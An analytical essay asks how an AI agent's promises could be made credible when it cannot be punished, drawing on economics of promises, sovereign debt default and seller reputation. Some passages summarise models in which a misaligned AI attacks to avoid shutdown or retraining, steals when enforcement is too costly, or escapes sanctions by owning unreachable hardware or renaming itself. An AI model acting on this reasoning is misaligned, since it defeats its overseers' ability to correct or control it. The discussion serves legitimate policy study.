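# What could make an AI system's promises credible when it cannot be punished

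## When a promise is credible, and why an AI may be beyond punishment

People usually believe a promise because the promisor would be worse off for breaking it, for example by having to pay damages, forfeiting a deposit or losing a good customer. An AI system may own nothing that a court could take, and a sufficiently powerful one may be able to resist enforcement. Suppose that an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, asks a company for computing power today and promises in return to deliver a large piece of software in three months. The company has to provide the computing power first, so until the software arrives it has only the agent's word.

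The philosopher David Hume described how a lack of trust can leave both sides worse off in *Of the obligation of promises*, part of the *Treatise* of 1739–40. Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and both would gain by harvesting together, today on one farm and tomorrow on the other. But neither feels any kindness for the other or expects help to be returned, so each works alone and both lose their harvests. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) presents the same problem as a game devised by the economist David Kreps. One player can walk away, which leaves both with 0, or trust the other. The trusted player then either honours the trust, for a payoff of 1 each, or betrays it, taking 2 and leaving the first player with −1. If they play only once, the trusted player gains more by betraying, so the first player walks away and both get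 0 instead of 1.

### What words alone can do

"I plan to deliver in March" states an intention, which may change. A promise is meant to give the other party something firmer. On the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out, someone who deliberately assures another person that they will do something, knowing that the other wants the assurance, must do it unless the other agrees to release them or some special justification applies. Hume thought a promise adds a stake, because a speaker who says "I promise" accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if they fail to keep it.

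A promise is credible when the promisee has good reason to expect the promisor to keep it. Whether the promise is morally binding is a separate question. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects much of the next one. Most people would say that the friend still ought to keep it, but no sensible person would lend the friend money because of it.

An agent may try to close the gap with more detailed and more solemn assurances. Economists call messages cheap talk when they require no sacrifice to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can carry information when the two sides want the same thing. In one example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant knows her own ability. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe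 her. If the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim to high ability, because she would make it either way.

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for announcements about future conduct. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner", said to a friend the speaker hopes to eat with, passes both tests. The agent's promise of software fails both. The agent wants the company to believe the promise whether or not the software will ever arrive, and once the agent has the computing power, the company's belief gives it no reason to do the work. Farrell and Rabin give the example of two partners who each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work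 hard and 6 if both slack, but if only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Each partner does better by slacking whatever the other does, and promising to work hard doesn't change the payoffs.

They add that people lie less than this theory predicts. In one bargaining experiment, participants did better than they could have if everyone had lied whenever it benefited them. Some people evidently tell the truth even when it is against their interest. Whether an AI system has any such disposition depends on how its developers trained it, and its own assurances that it does are also cheap talk.

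### The credibility condition

If words alone do not make a promise credible, the payoffs from keeping or breaking it must. Thomas Hobbes held that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will perform unless some power can compel it, since "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition and greed. Hume pointed instead to the business that a promise-breaker would lose. One inequality can express both compulsion and lost business.

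In Gibbons and Henderson's set-up, time is divided into three-month periods. The agent earns C in each period as long as it keeps its word and the company keeps dealing with it. If the agent breaks its promise, it earns D in that period, which is more than C. The company then stops dealing with it, so it earns only P, which is less than C, in every later period. The gain from breaking the promise is g = D − C, and the loss in each later period is v = C − P.

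A loss next period weighs less with the agent than a loss now. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much less: v lost next period counts as δv today, v lost the period after that as δ²v, and so on. Call the whole sum X. Everything after its first term is the same sum again, put off by one period, so X = δv + δX, which gives X = δv/(1−δ). (Gibbons and Henderson write the multiplier as 1/r, where r is an interest rate. With δ = 1/(1+r) the two are equal.) Breaking the promise therefore does not pay as long as

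g ≤ δv/(1−δ).

Two other costs may follow a breach. One is a sanction, meaning a cost that someone imposes afterwards, such as damages, seizure or shutdown. The other is the loss of a bond, something of value that the promisor posted in advance. Each counts at its expected size, the amount multiplied by the chance of actually losing it. Writing s for the expected sanction and b for the expected loss of the bond gives the credibility condition:

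g ≤ s + b + δv/(1−δ).

Suppose the agent would gain 100 units by putting the computing power to some other use. A court might award 80 in damages, but the company has only a one in four chance of collecting, so s is 20. The agent has posted a bond of 40 that it would lose with probability three quarters, so b is 30. Continued dealings are worth 10 a period and δ is 0.9, so the value of future dealings is 0.9 × 10 / 0.1, or 90. The right-hand side adds up to 140, which exceeds the temptation of 100, so the company can reasonably hand over the computing power.

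The result is more fragile than the margin of 40 suggests. If δ falls to 0.8, the future is worth 40 instead of 90, the total drops to 90, and the promise fails. Since δ includes the chance that the relationship will end anyway, an agent whose developer may replace it next quarter has a low δ however patient it is. Malcomson (2010), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, a survey of agreements that hold without courts, identifies two further limits. If the promisee would notice a breach only half the time, the prospect of losing future dealings deters only half as well. And v counts only what the promisor would earn beyond its next-best option, so if competition has driven profits to zero, the promisor loses nothing when a customer leaves. The temptation g can also change. Gibbons and Henderson show that parties can cooperate for years and stop on the day an unusually large temptation arrives,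 so the promise's credibility depends on g when the software is due, which may be well above g when the agent made the promise.

If s is zero, the right-hand side in the example falls to 120 and the promise is still credible. Without the bond it would fall to 90, less than the 100 to be gained by cheating, and the promise would not be credible. The condition is now g ≤ b + δv/(1−δ), and most ways of making an unpunishable promisor credible change one of its terms. Reputation and repeat business affect v and δ, and they are a large part of why governments can borrow from lenders who cannot force them to repay. Bonds and escrow (resources that a third party holds until the promisor performs) raise b. A structural restraint, which limits what the promisor is able to do, lowers g. For example, if the computing power runs only the promised job, there is little to gain by cheating. A trained reluctance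 to break one's word would add a new term to the right-hand side, an internal deterrent that nobody has to impose. It is also possible to make s positive again by having a solvent person or company answer for the promise, or by giving the AI legal standing and property of its own.

### Three ways of being beyond sanction

The expected sanction can be zero for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ with them.

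Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay what a court would order, and the economist Steven Shavell modeled how such defendants behave. An AI agent with no property is an extreme case. Giving it property may not help much if its owner chooses the amount. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so if the law made them persons, owners could spread an activity over many of them with very little capital in each. A promisee with a valid claim against one of these entities could then collect very little.

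A promisor may also own a great deal and still be beyond punishment. A sovereign state is the familiar example, since sovereign immunity keeps its property out of other states' courts unless it consents or an exception applies. For an AI, the obstacle to punishment would be its strength. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that wants zinc and can either buy it from humans or steal it. If it steals, the humans can punish it with measures such as fines or caps on its electricity and computing power, but punishing it also costs them something. Thompson finds that the AI trades when punishing would cost the humans less than tolerating the theft, and steals when it would cost more. So an AI can escape punishment well before it is invincible if enforcement costs more than the breach is worth, as it does for many small debts between humans. Thompson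 concludes that trying to punish a far stronger AI, one that can evade or undo any penalty, is never worthwhile.

The last possibility is that the AI already expects the worst. A threat works only if the promisor would otherwise expect something better, and in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend) would not. Its owner has every reason to get rid of it. In their example, a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement at 80 percent, and the law lets owners delete their software. The AI, in turn, has reason to stop them. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between "humans" and "AIs". If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side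 does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and for humans "attack" covers shutdown, retraining and total control. The AI therefore expects humans to attack anyway, so a threat of damages or criminal penalties adds "no marginal disincentive". They cite the economist George Stigler's observation that a person already facing execution has no further penalty to fear.

In the credibility condition, the sanction s is the difference between what the promisor expects after a breach and what it expects after keeping its word. Suppose shutdown would be a loss of 200 units to the agent, apart from any lost business, and would certainly follow a breach. If an agent that keeps its word still faces a 10 percent risk of shutdown, the sanction is 0.9 × 200, or 180, which by itself outweighs a temptation of 100. If the risk is 95 percent, the sanction is only 10. A high risk of shutdown also reduces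 the value of future dealings. An agent with a 95 percent chance of being gone by next quarter has a δ of at most 0.05, so the future dealings that were worth 90 in the earlier example are worth about half a unit.

This argument depends on the AI expecting much the same treatment however it behaves. An owner could in principle change that expectation by visibly keeping well-behaved systems in service, but Salib and Goldstein doubt that the AI would believe a promise to do so, since humans would still gain by going back on it later. They also grant that the relationship might be a different game, with less reason to strike first, and that some of their results are sensitive to the payoffs. Finally, the argument is about misaligned systems, and an AI whose goals its owner shares has less to fear from the owner and probably less to gain by cheating. Within those limits the argument seems right,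 and it explains why their remedy is to give AIs something to lose. In a shorter version, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), they hold that once AIs can own property and make contracts, ordinary penalties would deter them much as they deter people and corporations.

### Whose promise it is in late 2026

Under current law, as Salib and Goldstein describe it, an AI system has neither rights nor duties and belongs to whoever created it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) states that a program that shops on a customer's behalf cannot enter agreements or bear liability because it is software. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* reaches the same conclusion for India.

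If the agent's promise binds anyone, it binds a principal, the person or company for whom the agent acts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, suggests that purchases by an AI agent can be valid transactions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) quotes a similar US statute, under which a contract made by an electronic agent is valid if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. Courts largely decide when it is. Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for its website's chatbot, but the tribunal treated the chatbot as simply part of the website, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin recounts. Cases are harder when an agent goes beyond what its principal authorised, and for these *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses the rules for human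 agents as a guide.

Legislators and scholars are debating whether to rule out personhood for AI. In September 2026, Kentucky state representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that personhood for AI would be both unjustified and disastrous.

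In practice, the company asked to lend computing power today should make fairly ordinary checks on who stands behind the agent, whether that party authorised the deal and whether it can pay. If the answers are good, s is well above zero and the promise is about as credible as any other commercial promise from the firm behind the agent. The principal can stop, alter or replace an agent that is not doing the work, so it does not need the agent to fear anything.

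The question is mainly about systems for which that stops being true. Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are at least somewhat misaligned, can plan strategically and have moderate power to act in the world without a human overseeing each step. Such a system might make promises that no principal authorised, or that none would honour. Thompson considers a more distant case, a superintelligence that no government could punish at all. Between today's agents and that point, there is probably a long period in which people can still impose sanctions but must give up more and more to do so. The value of s then depends on whether they would accept that loss.

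## Why states repay debts that no court can force them to pay

Foreigners have lent to governments for centuries with little means of making them pay. A government's most valuable property lies inside its own borders, under the control of its own courts and police, and sovereign immunity protects much of the rest from foreign courts. According to Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, an unpaid lender can sue in the borrower's courts, which may refuse the case, or in the courts of the lender's own country, which often refuse too. A lender that wins must still find something to seize. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, by Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff, describes the assets that most poorer countries hold abroad as trivial next to their debts.

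Lenders have often lost money when states defaulted. Eaton and Gersovitz report that 77 percent of the Latin American dollar loans held by Americans were in default on interest at the end of 1935. *Norms and Troubled Sovereign International Debt* (Armijo and Sood, 2025) cites a study of 321 debt restructurings over 200 years in which foreign private creditors lost 45 percent on average. Yet *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1995) cites work by economic historians showing that lending to foreign states was very profitable overall, with returns that compared well with those on the debt of the lenders' own governments. Presumably enough states kept their promises for the interest they paid to make up for the losses on the others.

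### The threat of being refused credit

Eaton and Gersovitz argue that a country repays so that it can borrow again. A country whose harvests vary wants to keep its consumption steady, so it borrows in bad years and repays in good ones. If its government repays in a good year, the country consumes less that year but can borrow when the crops next fail. If the government refuses, it keeps the money, but lenders turn it away from then on (forever, in the simplest version of the argument). The gain from refusing grows with the size of the debt, while the loss, which is the ability to even out future consumption, stays the same. There is therefore a largest debt at which repaying is still the better choice, and well-informed lenders will not lend beyond it.

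For sovereign debt, s and b in the credibility condition are zero, g is what the country gains by keeping the money instead of repaying it, and v is what access to credit is worth to the country in a typical year.

The threat of exclusion from future borrowing deters some countries from defaulting more than others. A country whose income varies widely from year to year has the most to lose from exclusion, but Eaton and Gersovitz note that it is also more likely to have a run of bad years, when the temptation to default is greatest. A fast-growing country may borrow against its future income and expect never to need lenders again once repayments start. A government that plans to borrow only once will default as soon as it has to pay out more than it receives, and lenders who foresee this will not lend to it at all. Lenders cannot replace exclusion with a higher interest rate after a default,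 because a borrower that does not intend to repay does not care what rate it promises.

For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a failed harvest is a period when it needs far more computing power than it has. A system whose needs vary this much benefits from renting capacity at short notice, and would lose that benefit if every supplier refused it. A system whose needs are steady, or which expects soon to need no suppliers, would lose much less.

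### A defaulter that insures itself

*Sovereign Debt* (Bulow and Rogoff, 1988) argues that the threat of being refused credit cannot support any lending by itself. People who will not lend to a defaulter may still accept its money, so a country that can no longer borrow can save abroad or pay in advance for insurance against a bad harvest. The money it withheld from its creditors is enough to get started.

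Suppose a country produces 120 in a good year and 80 in a bad one, each equally likely, and owes 100 at 10 percent interest. It pays its lenders 30 in every good year and receives 10 from them in every bad one. The lenders therefore receive 10 a year on average, which is the interest on the debt, and the country consumes 90 every year.

Now a good year comes, 30 is due, and the government refuses to pay. It spends 18.2 of the 30 on a contract with a foreign insurer, which will pay 40 next year if the harvest is bad and nothing if it is good. (The expected payout is 20, and 20 a year from now is worth 20/1.1, or 18.2, today.) That leaves 101.8 to consume. Next year the country has 120 again, either from a good harvest or from output of 80 plus 40 from the insurer, so the government can buy the same contract and still have 101.8 left. By defaulting, the country consumes 101.8 a year instead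 of 90, with no more risk than before.

Bulow and Rogoff's general proof takes the same route. Let W be the present value of everything the country will produce from this year on, and D the expected present value of everything it will pay its lenders. Let y be this year's output and P this year's payment. The debt can never be worth more than all the country's future output, so there is some smallest fraction k, between 0 and 1, for which D never exceeds kW. Suppose k is above zero. At some point the debt must come so near its limit that D is greater than k(W − y), since otherwise a smaller k would have done. The country defaults at that point. In that year and every later one it buys a one-year contract that costs

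A = k(W − y) − (D − P)

and that pays G = kW − D the following year, at that year's values of W and D. Because D never exceeds kW, G is never negative, so the insurer never has to rely on the country to pay anything later. The expected value of G is exactly A plus a year's interest, so a competitive insurer will accept the deal. In the year of the default the country pays A, which is less than the P it owed. In each later year it pays A and receives G, a net cost of P − ky, which is ky less than its lenders would have taken. Whatever the terms of the debt, then, a moment comes when the country does better by abandoning it. The only escape is for k to be zero, which means no debt.

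The proof assumes little about the country's tastes beyond a preference for more over less, but it assumes a good deal about markets. Many investors abroad compete for the country's business and care only about their expected return. The country is too small to affect world interest rates, and everyone can observe the harvests and prices on which its contracts depend. Most importantly, the country has a safe place to put its money. Foreign insurers' own courts make them honor their contracts, and the old creditors cannot seize what the country holds with those insurers after it defaults.

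Bulow and Rogoff then let creditors impose direct costs on a defaulter, for instance by obstructing its trade. The country can now borrow, but only up to the expected present value of those costs. A good repayment record does not raise that limit, because v, as defined earlier, counts only what the promisor earns beyond its next-best option, and here that option is at least as good as staying with the lenders. With v at zero, only s and b can give the country a reason to repay. If a particular lender offers something that others cannot, the borrower has a reason to stay, but only up to the cost of moving its business elsewhere.

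Owning computing hardware would do for an AI what investing abroad does for a state, because the more capacity an AI owns outright, the less its suppliers can withhold. Without any sanction, the agent in the earlier example stood to lose 90 in future dealings and its bond of 30 if it gave in to a temptation of 100. Suppose it could use the proceeds of cheating to buy machines that gave it 8 of the 10 units a quarter that those dealings were worth. Then v would fall to 2 and future dealings would be worth 18. With the bond, the agent would stand to lose 48, less than half the temptation.

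Stolen computing time would not achieve this by itself. A host that notices the theft takes its processors back, and processor time cannot be stored. The agent would have to turn what it took into something that lasts, such as money, or hardware in a place where nobody will switch it off. It would then need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips. If only a few firms supply those and they refuse to deal with the agent, exclusion regains much of its deterrent effect.

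### Why walking away may be harder than it looks

Countries generally do not default in their best years and live off their foreign savings. Bulow and Rogoff's own explanation was that the old creditors would seize the savings. The courts that can make a foreign insurer pay the defaulter can also order it to pay the defaulter's unpaid creditors instead. Aguiar and Amador treat this as the most straightforward reply in their 2013 survey, *Sovereign Debt*. It explains how lending can survive, but it relies on a legal sanction rather than reputation.

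In Kletzer and Wright's model, no court can enforce either side's promises, so a lender can also keep a borrower's money. A borrower that defaults and still wants insurance must find a new partner and pay first, and no authority will make that partner pay out when the harvest fails. The original lender gives no more help until the borrower accepts terms that give the lender all the gains from their relationship. If a rival lender tries to rescue the borrower, other lenders tempt the borrower into breaking its agreement with the rival too. Rivals who expect this stay away. Kletzer and Wright call this "cheating the cheater", and it doesn't depend on public spirit because those who do it come out ahead. Permanent exclusion lacks this advantage. Both sides would be inclined to call it off, because a fresh agreement would leave them better off.

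Their reply matters for AI because it depends on whether the defaulter's own property is safe. AI systems currently have no legal rights. If an agent paid a data-centre operator in its own name for a year of capacity in advance, and the operator kept the money without providing the capacity, the agent could not sue. This would make it hard for an AI to build up the private reserve that Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter relies on, so the threat of exclusion would deter it more. Laws that made an AI's savings secure would weaken the threat, unless they also let the people it had cheated seize those savings.

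Another reply is that governments want more from foreigners than credit. Aguiar and Amador cite work by Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe in which a government that defaults also loses its reputation in other relationships, with consequences for trade, output or investment. Savings abroad can make up for lost credit, but they cannot restore the trust of a mining company that now expects to lose its mine. Bulow and Rogoff had allowed that if default set off a trade war, this could support lending up to the cost of the trade war, but they counted it as a penalty from outside the lending relationship and not as a reputation for repayment. The distinction matters little to the promisee, since either way the promisor loses something it cannot supply to itself. An AI that owned all the hardware it needed would no longer need hosts, but it might still want customers, banks and people willing to do physical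 work.

Aguiar and Amador also describe Amador's argument that political rivalry can make a state's promises to lenders more credible. A state can insure itself only if it leaves its savings alone until a bad year comes. If rival groups take turns in government, each has reason to spend the money before the next one can, and the state fails to save. It then needs lenders, which gives it a reason to repay them. An AI system with one stable set of goals would have no such rivals and might save very patiently, in which case its promises would lack this support.

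### What defaulting has cost

These arguments leave open how much a defaulter loses, and economists have collected a lot of data on that. Bad economic times partly explain when states default. Aguiar and Amador report a study by Michael Tomz and Mark Wright of 169 defaults in a sample of 175 countries. Output was on average 1.6 percentage points below its trend when a default began. But more than a third of the defaults began when income was at or above trend, and countries often went through recessions without defaulting.

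Lenders may treat a default in a real emergency as something both sides expected from the start. On one reading that Aguiar and Amador discuss, a debt contract with the same payment every year is implicitly flexible, because lenders can see how the economy is doing and excuse part of the payment when it is doing badly. A country with a good excuse would then lose little by defaulting. Earlier research did find that defaulters paid about the same interest as other borrowers within a few years, but most of it recorded only whether a country had defaulted, not how much its creditors lost.

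In *Sovereign Defaults*, Cruces and Trebesch (2011) measured lenders' losses in all 180 restructurings of debt to foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010, in 68 countries. For each they calculated the "haircut", the percentage by which the new debt was worth less than the old when both are discounted at the same interest rate. The average was 37 percent, and half of the haircuts were either below 23 percent or above 53 percent. They then followed the interest rates on 47 countries' bonds, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for conditions in each year. A haircut 22 percentage points larger went with borrowing costs 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring, and still 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth. It also went with a 50 percent lower chance of returning to the market in any given year. Countries that impose large losses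 may also be in deeper trouble, so some of this could reflect lenders' worries about the future rather than their past losses. But the pattern is what one would expect if lenders respond to how badly a borrower treated them.

Complete exclusion from credit, however, is rare and short. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, used confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds taken out by public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. These records identify individual lenders. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at a country's total borrowing, which hides a new loan if the country repays more to other lenders at the same time. About two thirds of defaulters borrowed again from some private foreign lender within a year, usually long before they had settled with their old creditors. The median wait was nine months, compared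 with earlier estimates of three to seven years. Graf von Luckner and Horn show that if nine months without credit were the only penalty, the standard models could not explain how much states borrow or how rarely they default.

Research has found that the penalty for default is a loss of lenders. On average, more than half of a country's private foreign creditors never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53 percent on average and by about 90 percent in the fourth year, and it took more than a decade to recover fully. The remaining lenders were increasingly specialists in troubled borrowers, and the bond market stayed closed to the country for long periods.

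This partly answers Bulow and Rogoff's doubt about how many separate lenders could agree on how long to shut out a defaulter. They don't need to agree if enough of them separately decide to stop lending. Likewise, a company cheated by an AI agent would not have to organise a boycott for the agent to lose business. But the company could not count on every supplier refusing to deal with the agent, since one would probably accept its business on worse terms. If the agent in the example lost half of its 10 units a quarter after a breach instead of all of them, future dealings would count for 45 instead of 90. Adding the 30 from the bond gives 75, which is less than the temptation of 100.

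Researchers disagree about how much of states' repayment such losses explain. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, a 2009 survey by Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, found limited support for foreign sanctions or exclusion from credit as the main reason, and more for the damage that a default does at home. Eberhardt's *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default* compared four explanations using data on developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2015. Reputation and spillovers from other countries had the largest effects, and the evidence for punishment and for domestic politics was less convincing. The 2009 survey came before the haircut data and the World Bank loan records, so its doubts about credit-market losses probably deserve less weight now, but its point about damage at home still stands.

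### Gunboats and court orders

Creditors have sometimes been able to do more than refuse to lend. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2010), in *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment*, studied the years from 1870 to 1913, when powerful states punished some defaulters with gunboat diplomacy or "fiscal house arrest", in which outsiders took charge of the debtor's finances. After these punishments, the debtor managed its budget better, became far less likely to default on new debt, and spent no further time in default.

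These cases were exceptional. According to a 1929 review cited by Eaton and Gersovitz, creditor countries had rarely used military force to collect debts, although the threat of it could be enough to win them control over a debtor's finances. That control makes it harder to tell why debtors repaid. Once foreigners are collecting the customs duties, which debtors sometimes pledged to their lenders, the government may pay only because the money no longer passes through its hands. The method also depends on creditors being much stronger than the debtor. People could similarly take over a weak AI system's accounts, but a system too strong to punish is in the position of the stronger creditor state.

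By the 1930s the United States had stopped using force on behalf of its creditors, but the courts later became more useful to them. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 and the British State Immunity Act of 1978 made exceptions to immunity for a state's commercial dealings, and governments that borrow in New York or London commonly waive immunity in the bond contract. Diplomatic and military property generally remains protected. In *Sovereign Defaults in Court*, Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018) used four decades of data to show that creditor lawsuits had become increasingly common. Disputes in US and British courts also disrupted governments' access to international borrowing, since the courts can in effect impose a financial embargo.

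The best-known example is the litigation between NML Capital, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott Management, and Argentina. In December 2001 Argentina stopped paying on more than $80 billion of foreign debt. In exchanges in 2005 and 2010, holders of over 90 percent of that debt accepted new bonds worth much less. NML refused and sued for full payment. It won judgments in New York but could find little to seize. In 2012 it persuaded a court in Ghana to hold an Argentine naval training ship, but an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release the ship.

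NML succeeded instead through a clause in the old bonds, known as *pari passu*, in which Argentina had promised to rank its payments on them at least equally with its other foreign debt. In December 2011 a federal judge in New York, Thomas Griesa, held that Argentina had broken this promise by paying the new bonds while refusing to pay the old ones. In February 2012 he ordered that whenever Argentina paid what was due on the new bonds, it must also pay NML and its fellow plaintiffs what was due to them, which by then was the whole debt. He also barred the banks that handled the payments from helping Argentina get around the order. A federal appeals court upheld him, and in June 2014 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Argentina then sent the Bank of New York Mellon 539 million dollars for the new bondholders, but the bank could not pass it on. At the end of July Argentina defaulted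 again, on debt it was able and willing to pay. After a change of government, it settled in 2016, paying NML and three other funds about 4.65 billion dollars.

The court blocked payments that Argentina wanted to make, but never took anything from it. It could block them because they went through a bank in New York that had to obey. A court could put similar pressure on an AI system that rents its computing power, keeps its money in bank accounts or pays its suppliers through ordinary intermediaries. It would give its orders to the hosts and banks, so it would not need the AI's cooperation. If the AI ran on its own machines and dealt only with people outside the court's reach, the court would have nothing to block.

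The case offers a promisee limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, creditors have found the tactic hard to repeat. In December 2016 Griesa ruled in a later case against Argentina that a government does not break such a clause merely by paying some creditors and not others, and many newer bonds state that the clause does not require proportional payment. Second, the case took over fourteen years from default to settlement. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 a quarter would value a penalty that far away at less than half a percent of its face value. Some of the harm to Argentina came much sooner, because the dispute made it hard to borrow abroad, and this early harm would matter far more to an impatient promisor than the final settlement.

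### Where the comparison with states breaks down

States sometimes repay their debts because outsiders supply the money. Since the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s, the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in difficulty, has also coordinated their creditors. Armijo and Sood write that most of its new loans in such crises have gone to repay private lenders, while the debtor ended up owing more. The record of repayment therefore partly reflects how much rich countries and their banks fear a default. A developer might keep an AI system's promises for it for similar reasons, but then the promisee is relying on the developer rather than the AI.

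A default also hurts a state's own population. Aguiar and Amador describe how domestic banks may hold large amounts of their government's bonds, so that a default leaves them less able to lend to local firms and moves wealth between citizens in ways that a government may regret. Panizza and colleagues found this domestic damage a more persuasive explanation for repayment than any foreign penalty. It gives a state a reason to repay even if every foreigner would forgive a default at once. An AI system has no citizens or banks of its own, and nothing obvious takes their place, so it lacks some of the reasons that states have for repaying.

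A state is also easy to recognise. Argentina's government changed several times between its default in 2001 and its settlement in 2016, but it was still the same state, because new governments inherit the debts of old ones. The decade-long loss of credit that Graf von Luckner and Horn measured depends on lenders knowing whom they are dealing with. If an AI system can be copied, retrained or renamed, people may not be able to tell whether it is the same one that broke an earlier promise.

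Territory gives a state a reason to repay, but it also protects the state from its lenders. A country cannot move its farmland and ports, and it will probably want to trade with its neighbours for as long as it exists, so it has a long future to protect. An AI system might move to another host or jurisdiction and leave its old counterparties behind. But a country that defaults keeps its farms, tax revenue and police, and no lender can shut them down. An AI on rented machines is far easier to discipline than any state in this respect, because its host can stop it within minutes. If it had hardware and a power supply that nobody else could reach, it would have something like a state's territory, but no population to suffer from a default and perhaps no lasting identity for lenders to remember.

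## Reputation as collateral when the promisor can be copied or renamed

A supplier that refuses to deal with cheats has to recognise them when they come back. This is usually easy with people and firms, because changing identity is slow and expensive. An AI agent might get a new name in seconds, or trade under several names at once. Its reputation can guarantee a promise only to the extent that the agent would lose something by abandoning its name.

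### How a good name works like a deposit

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask when sellers will keep their promises about quality if no court enforces them. In their model, buyers can judge quality only after paying, and sellers care about nothing but money. If a seller cheats one buyer, all the others know by the next period and never trust that seller again.

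Even this does not always keep sellers honest. Suppose a careful job costs the agent 60, a shoddy one costs 40, and competition has driven the price of careful work down to 60. An honest agent then makes no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it can earn 20 by charging 60 for a shoddy job. Customers who expect this won't pay 60 to anyone, and careful work disappears from the market.

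Customers can prevent this by paying a premium of p above the cost of careful work, which an honest agent earns in every period. An agent that cheats saves 20 once but loses p in every later period, a loss worth 9p today at a discount factor of 0.9. The premium therefore has to be at least 20/9, or about 2.2. In the full model, a cheat can also sell extra units at the high price, so the necessary premium is larger. Klein and Leffler describe the premium as "protection money" that customers pay to make sellers perform.

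Customers should be wary of a seller that offers careful work for only 60, since it would lose nothing by cheating them. Rivals therefore cannot compete on price, so they spend money on things that would be worthless to them if their customers left, such as an expensive sign with the firm's name or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral, property a borrower pledges and forfeits on default. Once sellers have paid for these things, the premium gives them only a normal return on their investment.

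In the credibility condition, this collateral is the term δv/(1−δ). It equals 90 when δ is 0.9 and the agent's good name earns it 10 a period. If there is also a 20 percent chance each period that the dealings end for an unrelated reason, such as the developer withdrawing the model, the next period counts for only 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, as much as this one. The collateral then falls to 0.72 × 10 / 0.28, or about 26, and the premium that customers must pay for careful work rises from 2.2 to 7.8.

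### Whether customers notice and respond

These figures assume that customers discover every breach and all react. According to *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the theory by Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), the main influences on how well reputation works include how quickly buyers learn about past dealings and how sensitive they are to what they learn. If customers notice only half of an agent's breaches, and the customers who hear about a breach provide 60 percent of the agent's business, a name that could have secured 90 secures 27.

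In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured how much buyers will pay for a seller's good reputation. One of them, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on the site, where more than 2,000 customers had rated him favourably and one had complained. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots, then randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established account and the other to a new one. He gave all buyers the same service, and they could not tell from the listings that one dealer ran all the accounts.

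In the 198 pairs the researchers analysed, buyers were willing to pay the seller 8.1 percent more under his established name than under his new ones. He sold 63 percent of his lots under the old name and 56 percent under the new ones. The 95 percent confidence interval for the price premium is wide, running from just below zero to nearly 20 percent. But even a small premium can add up to useful collateral. For a dealer who sells every week and has a weekly discount factor of 0.99, losing an 8.1 percent premium permanently would cost about eight weeks' sales. If a new account could catch up after 50 weeks, the loss would be closer to three weeks' sales.

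The researchers then bought postcards from three of their own new accounts so that they could leave complaints, and Swanson sold another 35 matched pairs. One or two complaints made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay, so publishing a promisor's breaches is evidently not enough to make its customers leave. Yet complaints do predict trouble in earlier eBay data that Resnick and colleagues cite. Sellers with short, spotless records received a neutral or negative rating in 0.7 percent of sales, compared with 2.5 percent for those with one earlier blemish. eBay showed buyers a seller's net score automatically, but they had to click to see the complaints, and many may not have done so.

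### Sellers who are about to leave

Reputation also fails if everyone knows when a seller will stop trading. Klein and Leffler reason backwards from the last job. Suppose an agent will certainly shut down after its tenth job. It has no later business to protect, so it will cheat on the tenth, and customers who realise this won't pay for careful work. The agent will lose that business however it behaves on the ninth job, so it will cheat on the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier job, so customers won't pay for careful work even on the first.

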